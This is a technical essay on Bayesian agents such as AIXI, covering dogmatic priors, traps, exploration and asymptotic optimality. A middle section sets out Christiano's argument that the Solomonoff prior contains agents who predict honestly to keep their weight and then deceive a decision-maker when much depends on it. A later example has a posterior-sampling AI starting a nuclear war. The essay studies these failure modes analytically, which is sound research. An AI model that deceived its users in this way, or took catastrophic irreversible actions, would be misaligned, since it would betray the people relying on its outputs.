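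Suppose the agent lives for one step and, under the original prior, expects a reward of 0.8 from action 0 and 0.2 from action 1. The new prior gives equal weight to the original environment and its swapped version, so each action now has an expected reward of 0.5. If the agent lives longer, each step has its own switch that determines whether the actions are swapped. The agent may work out that its actions were swapped at step 1, but it learns nothing from this about step 2. Every policy has the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

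This machine is easy to dismiss as unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits and it works only for one particular agent lifetime. With the same machine, the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior makes an agent follow one fixed policy because, under that prior, deviating risks permanent zero reward. Such a prior can be built for any computable policy π, including a useless one such as "do nothing". The designer starts from any universal mixture ξ and chooses a small number ε, here 0.1.

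The next ingredient is a punishing environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. From the first time the agent does anything else, ν returns a reward of zero for ever. The designer combines the two into a new mixture,

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because ξ gives positive weight to every environment in the class and multiplying those weights by 0.05 keeps them positive. The definition allows the coefficients 0.5 and 0.05 to sum to less than one. If we rescale them to sum to one, ν's share is 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.91, and ξ's share is ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09.

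Now suppose the agent follows π and records a history h. Since ν copies ξ along this path, ν(h) = ξ(h), and the posterior weight of ν is

½ ν(h) / [½ ν(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.91.

The history cancels out, so the punishing hypothesis keeps a weight of 0.91 however long the agent follows π and whatever it sees. The agent can learn a lot about the consequences of following π, because the weights inside ξ change as usual, but it never gets evidence about whether the punishment is real.

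The agent assigns probability 0.91 to a future value of zero if it departs from π. With the remaining probability of 0.091, the future value is at most 1, so the agent values a departure at no more than 0.091. If it expects a value of 0.2 from following π, it stays with π, even though deviating might actually give a reward of 1 at every step. A single attempt would show whether it does, but the agent doesn't make one because it expects less value from deviating than from following π.

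The agent leaves π only if it expects so little reward from following π that it risks little by leaving, and a smaller ε lowers this threshold. Later rewards are discounted, so the designer can choose an ε small enough that the agent follows π until the remaining rewards are negligible. Leike and Hutter use this to prove that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI's value almost equal to that policy's value in every environment.

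In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can therefore keep the agent on an arm with reward 0.3 when the other arm's reward is 0.7. In a prediction task with reward 1 for each correct bit, it can keep the agent on a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. The matching-pennies players in the previous section had dogmatic priors.

The problem affects Bayesian agents generally if a designer may reweight their priors freely. An important exception is when the environments are all ergodic MDPs and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake does permanent harm.

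### Intelligence and Pareto optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(e) · V(π, e),

where V(π, e) is the value of π in environment e. This is simply the expected value of π under the universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided that the measure and the agent use the same prior.

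If AIXI and the intelligence measure use different priors, AIXI's score can be almost anything. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a very bad policy scores close to the minimum on a measure based on a different reference machine. Changing only the measure can also lower AIXI's score. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.9 and an ordinary universal mixture the remaining 0.1, AIXI scores at most 0.1, and a policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.9. With another choice of reference machine for the measure, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

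Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This definition does not depend on the weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments, so it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Take any policy π, and suppose that a rival does better in some environment. Then there is a history after which the two policies first take different actions. The class contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment.

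Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random, and Legg-Hutter intelligence distinguishes them only after someone has chosen the weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the reference machine.

### Can a designer rule out unnatural machines?

One could object that nobody would build an agent on a machine designed to sabotage it, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Müller suggested that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. His rigged machine can simulate the ordinary one if the user adds a single bit to the input, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one.

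He turned this into a random walk among universal machines. Feeding a universal machine random bits can make it behave like another universal machine, and more random bits can make it behave like a third. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was, and nobody would have to choose a starting machine.

Müller proved that the walk on the set of all universal machines has no stable pattern. He constructed an infinite series of machines in which the i-th turns into the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i) after reading i bits. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 29% chance of following the series forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but the result depends on the choice of set.

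He gives a more general reason why machine-dependence is hard to remove. Anyone can systematically rename the strings that a machine prints. Swapping the names of the million-bit random string and a very short string makes the random one simple. The renamed set of machines has all the same formal properties as the original, so we cannot tell from mathematics alone which names are right. This is a convincing argument against a unique natural machine, but a designer may only need to avoid the worst machines.

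One could restrict the choice of machine by requiring short interpreters in both directions between the agent's machine and a trusted reference machine. This excludes Müller's rigged machine and the indifference prior for a long lifetime, whose machine needs m bits to imitate the reference machine. It excludes a dogmatic prior only if the policy is complicated. By Leike and Hutter's estimate, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 needs about 4 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, ε and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" adds very little length. Kolmogorov's allowance of hundreds of bits may therefore be too generous for an agent. A difference of 300 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10⁹⁰.

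The better defence of an ordinary programming language is that it does not single out any one policy. A program that punishes every departure from "do nothing" should be about as long as one that punishes doing nothing, so their effects on the agent's decision should roughly cancel, and strong dogmatism would be unlikely to arise by accident. However, this argument is informal, and it does not show that the agent will explore enough or give real hazards the weight they deserve.

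### Forcing the agent to explore

Exploration is a more direct remedy. If the agent departs from π even once and then receives any reward above zero, the weight of the punishing environment ν drops from 0.91 to zero. An operator could force such a departure by overriding the agent's choices during a training period.

But a prior can also contain an environment that punishes departures only after the first thousand steps. Training for a thousand steps does not change that environment's weight relative to ξ. The operator would have to know in advance which hazards the prior exaggerates, and an operator who knew this could correct the prior directly.

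Another option is to add exploration to the Bayesian agent itself, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does, so that on any reference machine its value comes close on average to the best still attainable. Leike and Hutter have reservations about BayesExp because it has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and because it can satisfy the criterion by falling into a trap, where the best value still attainable may be very low.

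A dogmatic agent avoids trying anything new because it expects permanent loss, and AIXI avoids jumping off a cliff for the same reason. Exploration that ignores this expectation gets the dogmatic agent to try new actions, but it may also kill AIXI. So an agent that explores still needs a prior with reasonable weights.

### Simple programs that contain agents

Even on a natural machine, the shortest programs that fit the data may be dangerous. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some simple hypotheses might contain agents that deliberately manipulate the predictions of a universal prior. Xu (2020) sets out the argument step by step in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

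A very short program can simulate a whole universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules and can produce very complicated patterns. In some simple universes, intelligent agents may evolve and gradually gain control of their surroundings. A program used as a hypothesis must also specify an output channel, such as one cell read at regular intervals. Agents who control that cell can determine what the hypothesis predicts.

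These agents might work out that people in another universe use a universal prior to make important decisions. They could then output what those people observe, so that their hypothesis keeps its weight, and switch to a false prediction when a great deal depends on it. If the program that contains the agents is 10 bits shorter than the one that always predicts correctly, it has about a thousand times the weight. That ratio doesn't change as long as the two programs make the same predictions, just as the weight of ν doesn't change in the dogmatic prior.

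Solomonoff's bound still applies, because a hypothesis loses weight whenever it makes a false prediction. If the correct program is 500 bits long, the mixture makes at most 500 mistakes on a deterministic sequence. But the bound doesn't limit how much harm each mistake does, and one mistake may be enough for a manipulator who can choose when it happens.

The strongest disagreement concerns the output channel. In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, where Christiano restated his argument five years later, a critic replied that the agents cannot know how their universe produces output. For a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities. Specifying the right one takes about 127 bits, and the agents' intelligence doesn't help them guess it, because nothing they observe depends on the answer.

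Christiano answered that an honest hypothesis has the same difficulty, because an output rule that happens to read data from one particular camera on Earth is also very unlikely. The agents can target many possible rules at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized patterns or building vast numbers of cameras, and they can ignore rules they cannot influence. He conceded that the camera has some advantages, since it exists earlier in history and in a world with less going on, but he considered them small. His answer shows that the agents' ignorance does not defeat the argument by itself, but not that the manipulating program is shorter. Nobody has calculated either program's length, and the comparison may also depend on the reference machine.

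In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) accepts part of the argument, which he used to reject. He had thought that if a sound method of inference gives manipulators serious weight, people should too. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not model itself as running on a computer inside the universe it predicts, the same gap that causes the anvil problem. An honest hypothesis therefore has to use bits to locate the predictor. Manipulators care only about decision makers, so hypotheses involving them get much of that location without extra bits.

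Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For the argument to work, the manipulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to run many simulations. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators. Any real system would only approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument may not apply to the approximation.

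Abandoning simplicity weights might not remove the worry that the prior is malign. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument for this worry depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace the part that uses it.

### Penalising running time

Simplicity weights don't depend on how long a program runs. A short program that simulates a universe for billions of years gets the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once. Speed priors, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced, also penalise running time. Roughly, they divide a program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of length does.

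Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, while another has 120 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps. Simplicity weights favour the first by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. A speed prior adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, which gives 140 bits for the first and 130 for the second, so it favours the second by a factor of 2¹⁰, about a thousand.

This penalty is large for any hypothesis that has to simulate a universe before agents appear in it, so a speed prior is a natural reply to Christiano. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant proposes a stricter version that gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length, and none to programs that exceed a fixed running time. A computer can in principle run this version, and it retains a form of Solomonoff's bound. Compared with any predictor within the limits, it makes at most about as many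 extra mistakes as that predictor's program has bits.

Another participant objects that a limit on running time will usually exclude the true environment as well, since simulating our own universe would take an enormous amount of computation. The prior then has no grain of truth in the strict sense, so the predictor has to rely on shortcuts. The most successful shortcut may be another general learning program with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The first participant replies that scientists also rely on approximations, and that he only wants a computable predictor that works well. That standard is reasonable for a predictor, because it keeps seeing new data whatever it predicts. But an agent also relies on predictions about actions it has never taken, and past accuracy is weaker evidence that those predictions are right.

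A speed prior also does little to prevent dogmatism. Once the agent departs from the prescribed policy, the punishing environment only has to return zeros, and few programs run faster than that.

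## Why some hazards cannot be learned by trial

Extra exploration can free an agent from a dogmatic prior, but only if the agent can recover from what it tries. When a mistake does permanent damage, the agent may learn too late that the action was dangerous.

### What makes a hazard a trap

A trap, as Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is a state that forces linear regret on any agent that reaches it. This means that the agent's total loss keeps growing in proportion to time, whatever it does afterwards. For an MDP, Kosoy makes this precise by comparing actions. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest value the agent can still obtain after taking action a in state s, on the scale where a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. Let Q⁰(s, a) be the limit of this value as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so that only the long run counts. Action a enters a trap if

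Q⁰(s, a) < max over a′ of Q⁰(s, a′).

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a fall would make it lose 50 steps of reward before it fully recovered. With discount factor γ, the fall reduces the robot's value by a fraction 1 − γ⁵⁰, which is about 39% at γ = 0.99 but only 0.5% at γ = 0.9999. The loss approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so the fall is not a trap. If the fall instead bends a wheel and cuts every later reward to 0.9, the robot loses 10% of its value at any γ, so the fall is a trap even though the robot keeps working.

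The definition compares the actions available in one state, so a loss that the robot can't avoid doesn't count as a trap. If its motor will burn out whatever it does, no action is worse than the others in the long run. Because the definition uses a limit, it also leaves out some very serious mistakes. An error that takes 10,000 steps to repair isn't formally a trap, but an agent with γ = 0.99 that makes it loses practically all of its discounted reward.

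### Two environments that no agent can learn

Kosoy uses two small environments to show why traps prevent learning. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but if the agent ever takes action b, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

Let p be the probability that an algorithm takes b on its first step. It has no evidence yet, so p is the same in both environments. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least pT in the first environment and at least (1 − p)T in the second. These bounds add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one environment. With T = 1,000, an algorithm that takes b with probability 0.1 has an expected regret of at least 100 in the first environment and at least 900 in the second. More computation doesn't help, and neither does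 running for longer, since the loss grows with T.

In the earlier two-armed bandit, pulling the worse arm lost the agent little reward and gave it evidence for its next choice. In Kosoy's pair of environments, a single action reveals with certainty which environment the agent is in, but if the agent chose wrongly, none of its later choices matter.

A prior reduces the expected loss but does not remove it. If the agent gives the first environment a weight of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy takes action a, and its Bayesian regret is 0.1 × T. The regret grows linearly with T under any prior that gives both environments positive weight. A safe third action may not help either. If the agent could wait and collect 0.5 at every step, waiting forever would give it a regret of T/2 in both environments.

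An untried action might lead to permanent high reward or to disaster, so the agent risks a great loss whether it tries the action or ignores it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

### How most guarantees avoid the problem

Most learning guarantees assume that the agent can make up for any error. Resetting the environment at regular intervals ensures this, as in the guarantee for PSRL. If Kosoy's environments reset every 20 steps, an agent that chooses wrongly loses 20 units in the first episode and then plays perfectly, so its regret never exceeds 20. Regular resets are a reasonable assumption for a video game or a simulator. Kosoy's counterexamples are surgery and an expensive spacecraft, where a simulation may not capture everything that matters and a real failure cannot be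 undone.

Another common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm in the RiverSwim test, relies on this assumption. The assumption excludes both of Kosoy's environments, because no action leads out of the zero-reward state.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses a condition called recoverability, which concerns reward rather than particular states. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, it can still get most of the value it would have had by following the best policy from the start. If a robot locks itself out of one room forever, its environment still meets this condition if there is equally good work in the other rooms.

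We can also leave the traps in the environment and measure regret against the best policy from the state the agent has already reached. Suppose an agent enters the trap in Kosoy's first environment at step 1, and the environment never resets. Its ordinary regret after 1,000 steps is 1,000. If we instead divide the time into 50 episodes of 20 steps and measure regret from the agent's state at the start of each episode, its regret is 20 in the first episode. It is zero in the other 49, where the agent counts as optimal because no policy earns anything from inside the trap.

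This measure can make a dangerous algorithm look good. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. For example, if an agent chooses at random between two actions on 1% of its steps, and one of them is always fatal, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

### Asymptotic optimality

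The best-known guarantee for general environments also starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy π strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t grows.

Here hₜ is the history the agent has produced, V(π, hₜ) is the value of continuing with π, and V*(hₜ) is the value of the best continuation. In random environments, this must hold with probability one. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy only needs the average of V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) over all steps so far to tend to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" meets both definitions. They consider this an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning when some mistakes are irreversible.

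Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. For computable discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A policy that approaches the optimum must stop making long runs of "down" after some point. But there is another computable environment in which a long enough run of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1 forever. Because the policy never makes that run, it gets the same rewards in both environments and misses the higher reward in the second.

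A policy that randomises can escape this construction, because there need not be a time after which it is certain to have stopped exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called Inq. Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, including random ones, if it looks only a bounded number of steps ahead. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

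Simpler exploration rules don't achieve this. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. Even if the agent runs forever, the expected number of times it explores at those steps is only ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2010, Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it is not, and extended the result to every prior that is fixed in advance. This failure is less dramatic than that of a dogmatic prior, but no choice of prior over all computable environments avoids it. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key step in Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

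A small example shows how this happens without any trap. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward, and divides the rest among the possible values of i, with ¼ on i = 0 and less on each later step. Its discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, trying action 1 once and repeating it only if it yields a reward has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59. Always taking action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 never yields a reward is now 102/103, or about 99%. Another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes action 0 forever. If action 1 starts yielding rewards at step 1,000, the agent will collect only half of the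 available reward from then on.

The agent has reasoned correctly. A failed attempt lowers its value by 0.05, and the chance of success has become too small to justify that loss. But asymptotic optimality requires the agent to also do well in the environment where i = 1,000, however improbable that environment is under the prior.

The same gap between doing well on average and doing well everywhere appears in much smaller classes of environments. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) point out that a Bayesian agent can fail even when its prior gives positive weight to every member of a finite class of deterministic environments. They propose an optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience has not ruled out. In a finite class, this agent eventually behaves optimally at every step, because it discards each hypothesis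 that its observations contradict. In Kosoy's pair, however, an optimistic agent takes one of the two actions, and it still meets the definition of asymptotic optimality if that action leads into the trap.

### Agents that try everything

Adding exploration to AIXI creates a danger of its own. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that enough exploration to guarantee asymptotic optimality is also enough to destroy the agent in a dangerous environment, unless the agent first loses the ability to destroy itself.

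Their main theorem has two premises:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- The true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. It may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed sequence of behaviour would cause the event with probability at least ε. For a delivery robot, the event might be its own destruction, the situation standing at the top of a staircase, and the behaviour driving forward for five steps.

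The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the robot returns to the top of the stairs infinitely often but drives forward only three times. Consider an alternative environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth drive forward, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If a program can simulate the true environment, another can simulate this one, so it belongs to the class in which the robot must do well. The robot never drives forward a fourth time, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the alternative one, it could obtain a value of 1 each time it reached the stairs, but its actual value stays lower because the true environment has no heaven. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the robot must drive forward infinitely often.

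If each attempt destroys a robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about one in 23,000.

In the alternative environment, an untried action leads to permanent reward, whereas in the punishing environment of a dogmatic prior it leads to permanent loss. A Bayes-optimal agent can weigh these possibilities by their probabilities, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to try the action eventually, however improbable the reward. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, although he worried that he might be missing an enormous benefit.

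A slightly weaker theorem applies to weakly asymptotically optimal agents, such as the Thompson-sampling agent. Its guarantee that an event will happen applies only if opportunities for the event continue to make up a positive fraction of all steps. Such an agent could therefore survive indefinitely if dangerous situations became rare enough.

"Incapacitated" refers to the other possibility, that the agent can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ordinary ability to reach this state. A robot that can drive and lift things can usually also drive off a roof. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. A robot might also satisfy the theorem without losing much ability by fencing off every drop around it. But the fences would have to block every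 recognisable route to destruction, and the robot would have to finish them before its exploration destroyed it.

The theorem gives no time limit, so it doesn't rule out an agent that works safely for a century before trying something fatal. The result is therefore of little use for predicting how long a particular machine will last, but it is strong evidence that asymptotic optimality is the wrong requirement in a dangerous environment.

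### Which premise could a designer give up?

A designer could try to provide a heaven by promising the agent near-maximal reward forever. An agent that recognised the promise could stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze its policy. The promise also wouldn't help with the asymptotically optimal agents described so far, because they try everything whether or not there is a heaven.

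A more practical option is to remove the danger by training the agent in a laboratory where every error is repairable. Plaut and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after deployment that didn't arise in the laboratory.

The most natural response is to give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable in light of their theorem. But this decision depends on the prior, which may be dogmatic, so the designer gets a sensible compromise between learning and safety only by choosing sensible prior weights.

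The remaining option is to stop asking for good performance in every computable environment. The proof depends on including the environment in which the fourth drive down the stairs leads to permanent bliss. A designer who rules out such environments can ask for much stronger guarantees in the rest.

### Learnable classes

A class of environments is learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment in the class, meaning that its average regret per step tends to zero as the time horizon grows. Regret is measured against the best policy followed from the beginning, so an agent that falls into a trap doesn't count as successful. Classes of bandits are learnable, and so are classes of finite MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

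Kosoy's pair of environments is not learnable, although each environment is learnable alone. An agent that knows it is in the first environment takes action a and has no regret. Learnability therefore depends on which environments the agent has to tell apart, and a class can contain many traps and still be learnable. The class of all computable environments contains Kosoy's pair, so that class isn't learnable either, whichever universal prior the agent uses.

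Suppose we add a third action, looking at a light, to both of Kosoy's environments. Looking takes one step and gives no reward, and the light is green in the first environment and red in the second. An agent that looks first has a regret of 1 in either environment, however long it runs. If the light is right only 90% of the time and each look is independent, the agent has to look repeatedly, but the number of looks it needs grows only logarithmically with T. Either way, the class is learnable even though both traps are still there. However, this works only because looking is harmless in every environment in the class. If we add a third environment in which looking is fatal and action a is safe, every first action is fatal in at least one environment, and the class is unlearnable again.

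In a learnable class, a Bayes-optimal agent needs no extra exploration if it is patient enough. Some algorithm's average regret tends to zero in every environment, so its average Bayesian regret does too. The Bayes-optimal policy for the same horizon has average Bayesian regret at least as low. Since every environment has positive prior weight, the policy's average regret in each one also tends to zero. The agent that gave up on action 1 did so because it cared little about the distant future, and with a discount factor closer to 1 it would have kept trying for longer. Greater patience doesn't help in Kosoy's pair, since it only makes the agent care more about what it stands to lose.

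When a class is unlearnable, the agent must get the missing information about the trap from something other than its own trials. The designer can put that information in the prior by giving little or no weight to environments in which a known danger is harmless. In some of the work that Plaut and colleagues review, the designer goes to the extreme of telling the agent in advance exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. The designer can also assume some structure that connects safe experience to dangerous cases, such as the light or a similarity between two staircases.

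The other source is outside help. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not a strong assumption for any task that people can already do, because those people have the knowledge. Transferring it to the agent is hard, since much of it is intuitive and difficult to express mathematically. She therefore lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser, and Plaut's and Cohen's groups use a mentor similarly. In Kosoy's pair, a single demonstration from someone who knows which action is safe would be enough for the agent to avoid the trap.

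## When a belief about a hazard changes what the agent does

An agent that has never encountered a trap can still avoid it if its prior gives the trap enough weight. The weight needed depends on what the agent would gain by taking the risk, and we can calculate it from a choice between two actions.

### The threshold

A robot can take a familiar route along a corridor or a new route down a staircase. Values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, and the corridor route is worth 0.9. If the stairs are safe, the new route is worth 1. If they are a trap, the robot breaks on its first trip and receives 0 reward from then on. The robot's prior assigns probability p to the trap, and for now nothing it can see from the corridor indicates whether the stairs are safe.

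Taking the stairs has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p, so the Bayes-optimal robot avoids them only if p exceeds 0.1. At p = 0.2 the stairs are worth 0.8, so the robot always takes the corridor and never falls. At p = 0.05 they are worth 0.95, so it takes them. If that prior is accurate, one in twenty such robots breaks, even though each chose correctly given its beliefs.

More generally, let f be the value of the familiar action, g the value of the new one if it is safe, and t its value if it is a trap. The agent avoids the new action when

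p > (g − f) / (g − t).

If the corridor were worth 0.99, a trap probability of just over 1% would keep the robot off the stairs. If the corridor were worth 0.5, the probability would have to exceed 50%. Two robots with the same belief about the stairs can therefore choose differently. The threshold also depends on the severity of the trap. If a fall left the robot with half its value, the original threshold of 10% would double to 20%.

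The threshold is low only because the damage is permanent. Suppose the robot loses only one step of reward when it falls and can then go back to the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.99, trying the stairs is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.99 × 0.9, and the robot avoids them only if p is above about 0.92. This threshold approaches 1 as the discount factor does, so a patient agent tests almost anything it can recover from. For the permanent trap, the threshold is 0.1 at every discount factor.

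### Looking before acting

A much smaller weight can protect the robot if it can check the stairs first. Suppose inspecting them from the top always reveals whether they are a trap and reduces the robot's reward by 0.01. After inspecting, the robot takes the stairs if they are safe and the corridor if they are not, so its expected reward is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.9 − 0.01, or 0.99 − 0.1p.

| Trap probability p | Corridor | Stairs at once | Inspect first |
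|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.989 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.895 |

Inspecting is the best choice when p is between about 0.011 and 0.9. At p = 0.05, the robot that would have gone straight down now inspects first and never falls. At p = 0.01, it still goes down without inspecting, because a 1% chance of ruin lowers its expected reward slightly less than inspecting does.

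This works because the prior links what the robot sees to what would happen if it went down. Two robots might both give the trap a weight of 0.05. Under the first robot's prior, the top step is loose in every environment where the stairs are a trap and firm in every environment where they are safe, so the robot can find out which it is in by looking at the step. Under the second robot's prior, loose steps are equally common in both kinds of environment. Its estimate stays at 0.05 whatever it sees, so it goes down without looking and saves the 0.01. A designer therefore can't predict what a robot will do only from how probable it considers the hazard.

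The step's firmness may be an imperfect sign of a trap. If it gives the right indication 90% of the time, a firm step lowers the trap probability from 5% to about 0.6%, and a loose one raises it to about 32%. Looking once is then worth 0.971, still more than taking the stairs at once, though about one robot in 200 sees a firm step and falls anyway. If leaning over to look could make the robot fall, a perfect inspection at p = 0.05 would stop being worthwhile once that risk exceeded about 3.5%.

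### Why posterior sampling tries the trap anyway

All this assumes that the agent averages over its hypotheses. An agent that uses posterior sampling instead acts on a single hypothesis drawn from its posterior, which is dangerous when a trap is permanent. At p = 0.2, where the Bayes-optimal robot keeps to the corridor, the sampling robot draws the safe environment 80% of the time and takes the stairs. If it draws the trap, it stays in the corridor, learns nothing about the stairs, and later draws again from the same beliefs. The chance that it still hasn't tried the stairs after three draws is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

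Increasing the weight on the trap only delays the attempt. At p = 0.99, the sampling robot takes the stairs on about one draw in a hundred, and after 500 draws the chance that it has tried them is over 99%. It also never inspects the stairs, because each environment it draws specifies whether they are safe, so looking would only lose it 0.01. It can still benefit from a sign that it happens to see without inspecting.

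Kosoy and a critic considered a much larger version of this problem when discussing her 2018 learning-theoretic agenda (updated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, 2023), a research programme that tries to understand intelligent agents through guarantees about how well they learn. The critic doubted that anything like reinforcement learning could handle threats such as nuclear war, because testing a theory of deterrence would mean starting wars. Kosoy answered that learning algorithms don't have to try everything. A posterior-sampling agent doesn't need to test what its beliefs already rule out.

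The critic replied with an example in which an AI gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. If the AI uses posterior sampling, it starts a war with probability 5% in each learning period. After 14 periods, the chance that it has started one is above one half. An agent that averaged over both hypotheses would weight the possible benefit by 5% and the catastrophe by 95%, and would almost certainly never start a war.

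Kosoy thought the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis, or sharply reduce its weight, before acting on it. The agent's initial policy favours the more probable view that war is bad, so it does much worse if war is good. However, Bayes' rule changes a hypothesis's weight according to how well it predicts what the agent sees, not how well the policy does under it, and until a war starts, both hypotheses may predict equally well. Kosoy's answer therefore needs a different way of assigning weights, and she proposed one.

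### Fears that nothing corrects

Her proposal also addresses the opposite error, overestimating a hazard. Suppose the stairs are safe and the robot, which cannot inspect them, gives the trap a weight of 0.2. It stays in the corridor and collects 0.9 at every step instead of 1. Because it gets no evidence that it is wrong, it never corrects its error. A robot that gives a real trap a weight of 0.05 discovers its error on its first trip, too late for the correction to help.

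In this example, the robot loses 0.1 from a false fear and 0.9 from false confidence, so a fairly small trap probability is enough to justify caution. If the corridor were worth only 0.1, the losses would be swapped, and the robot would avoid the stairs only if it were more than 90% sure of the trap. Adding the 0.01 inspection to the original example corrects both errors for any trap probability between about 0.011 and 0.9. A robot that starts at 0.95 doesn't inspect, because it expects to gain less than 0.01 from doing so.

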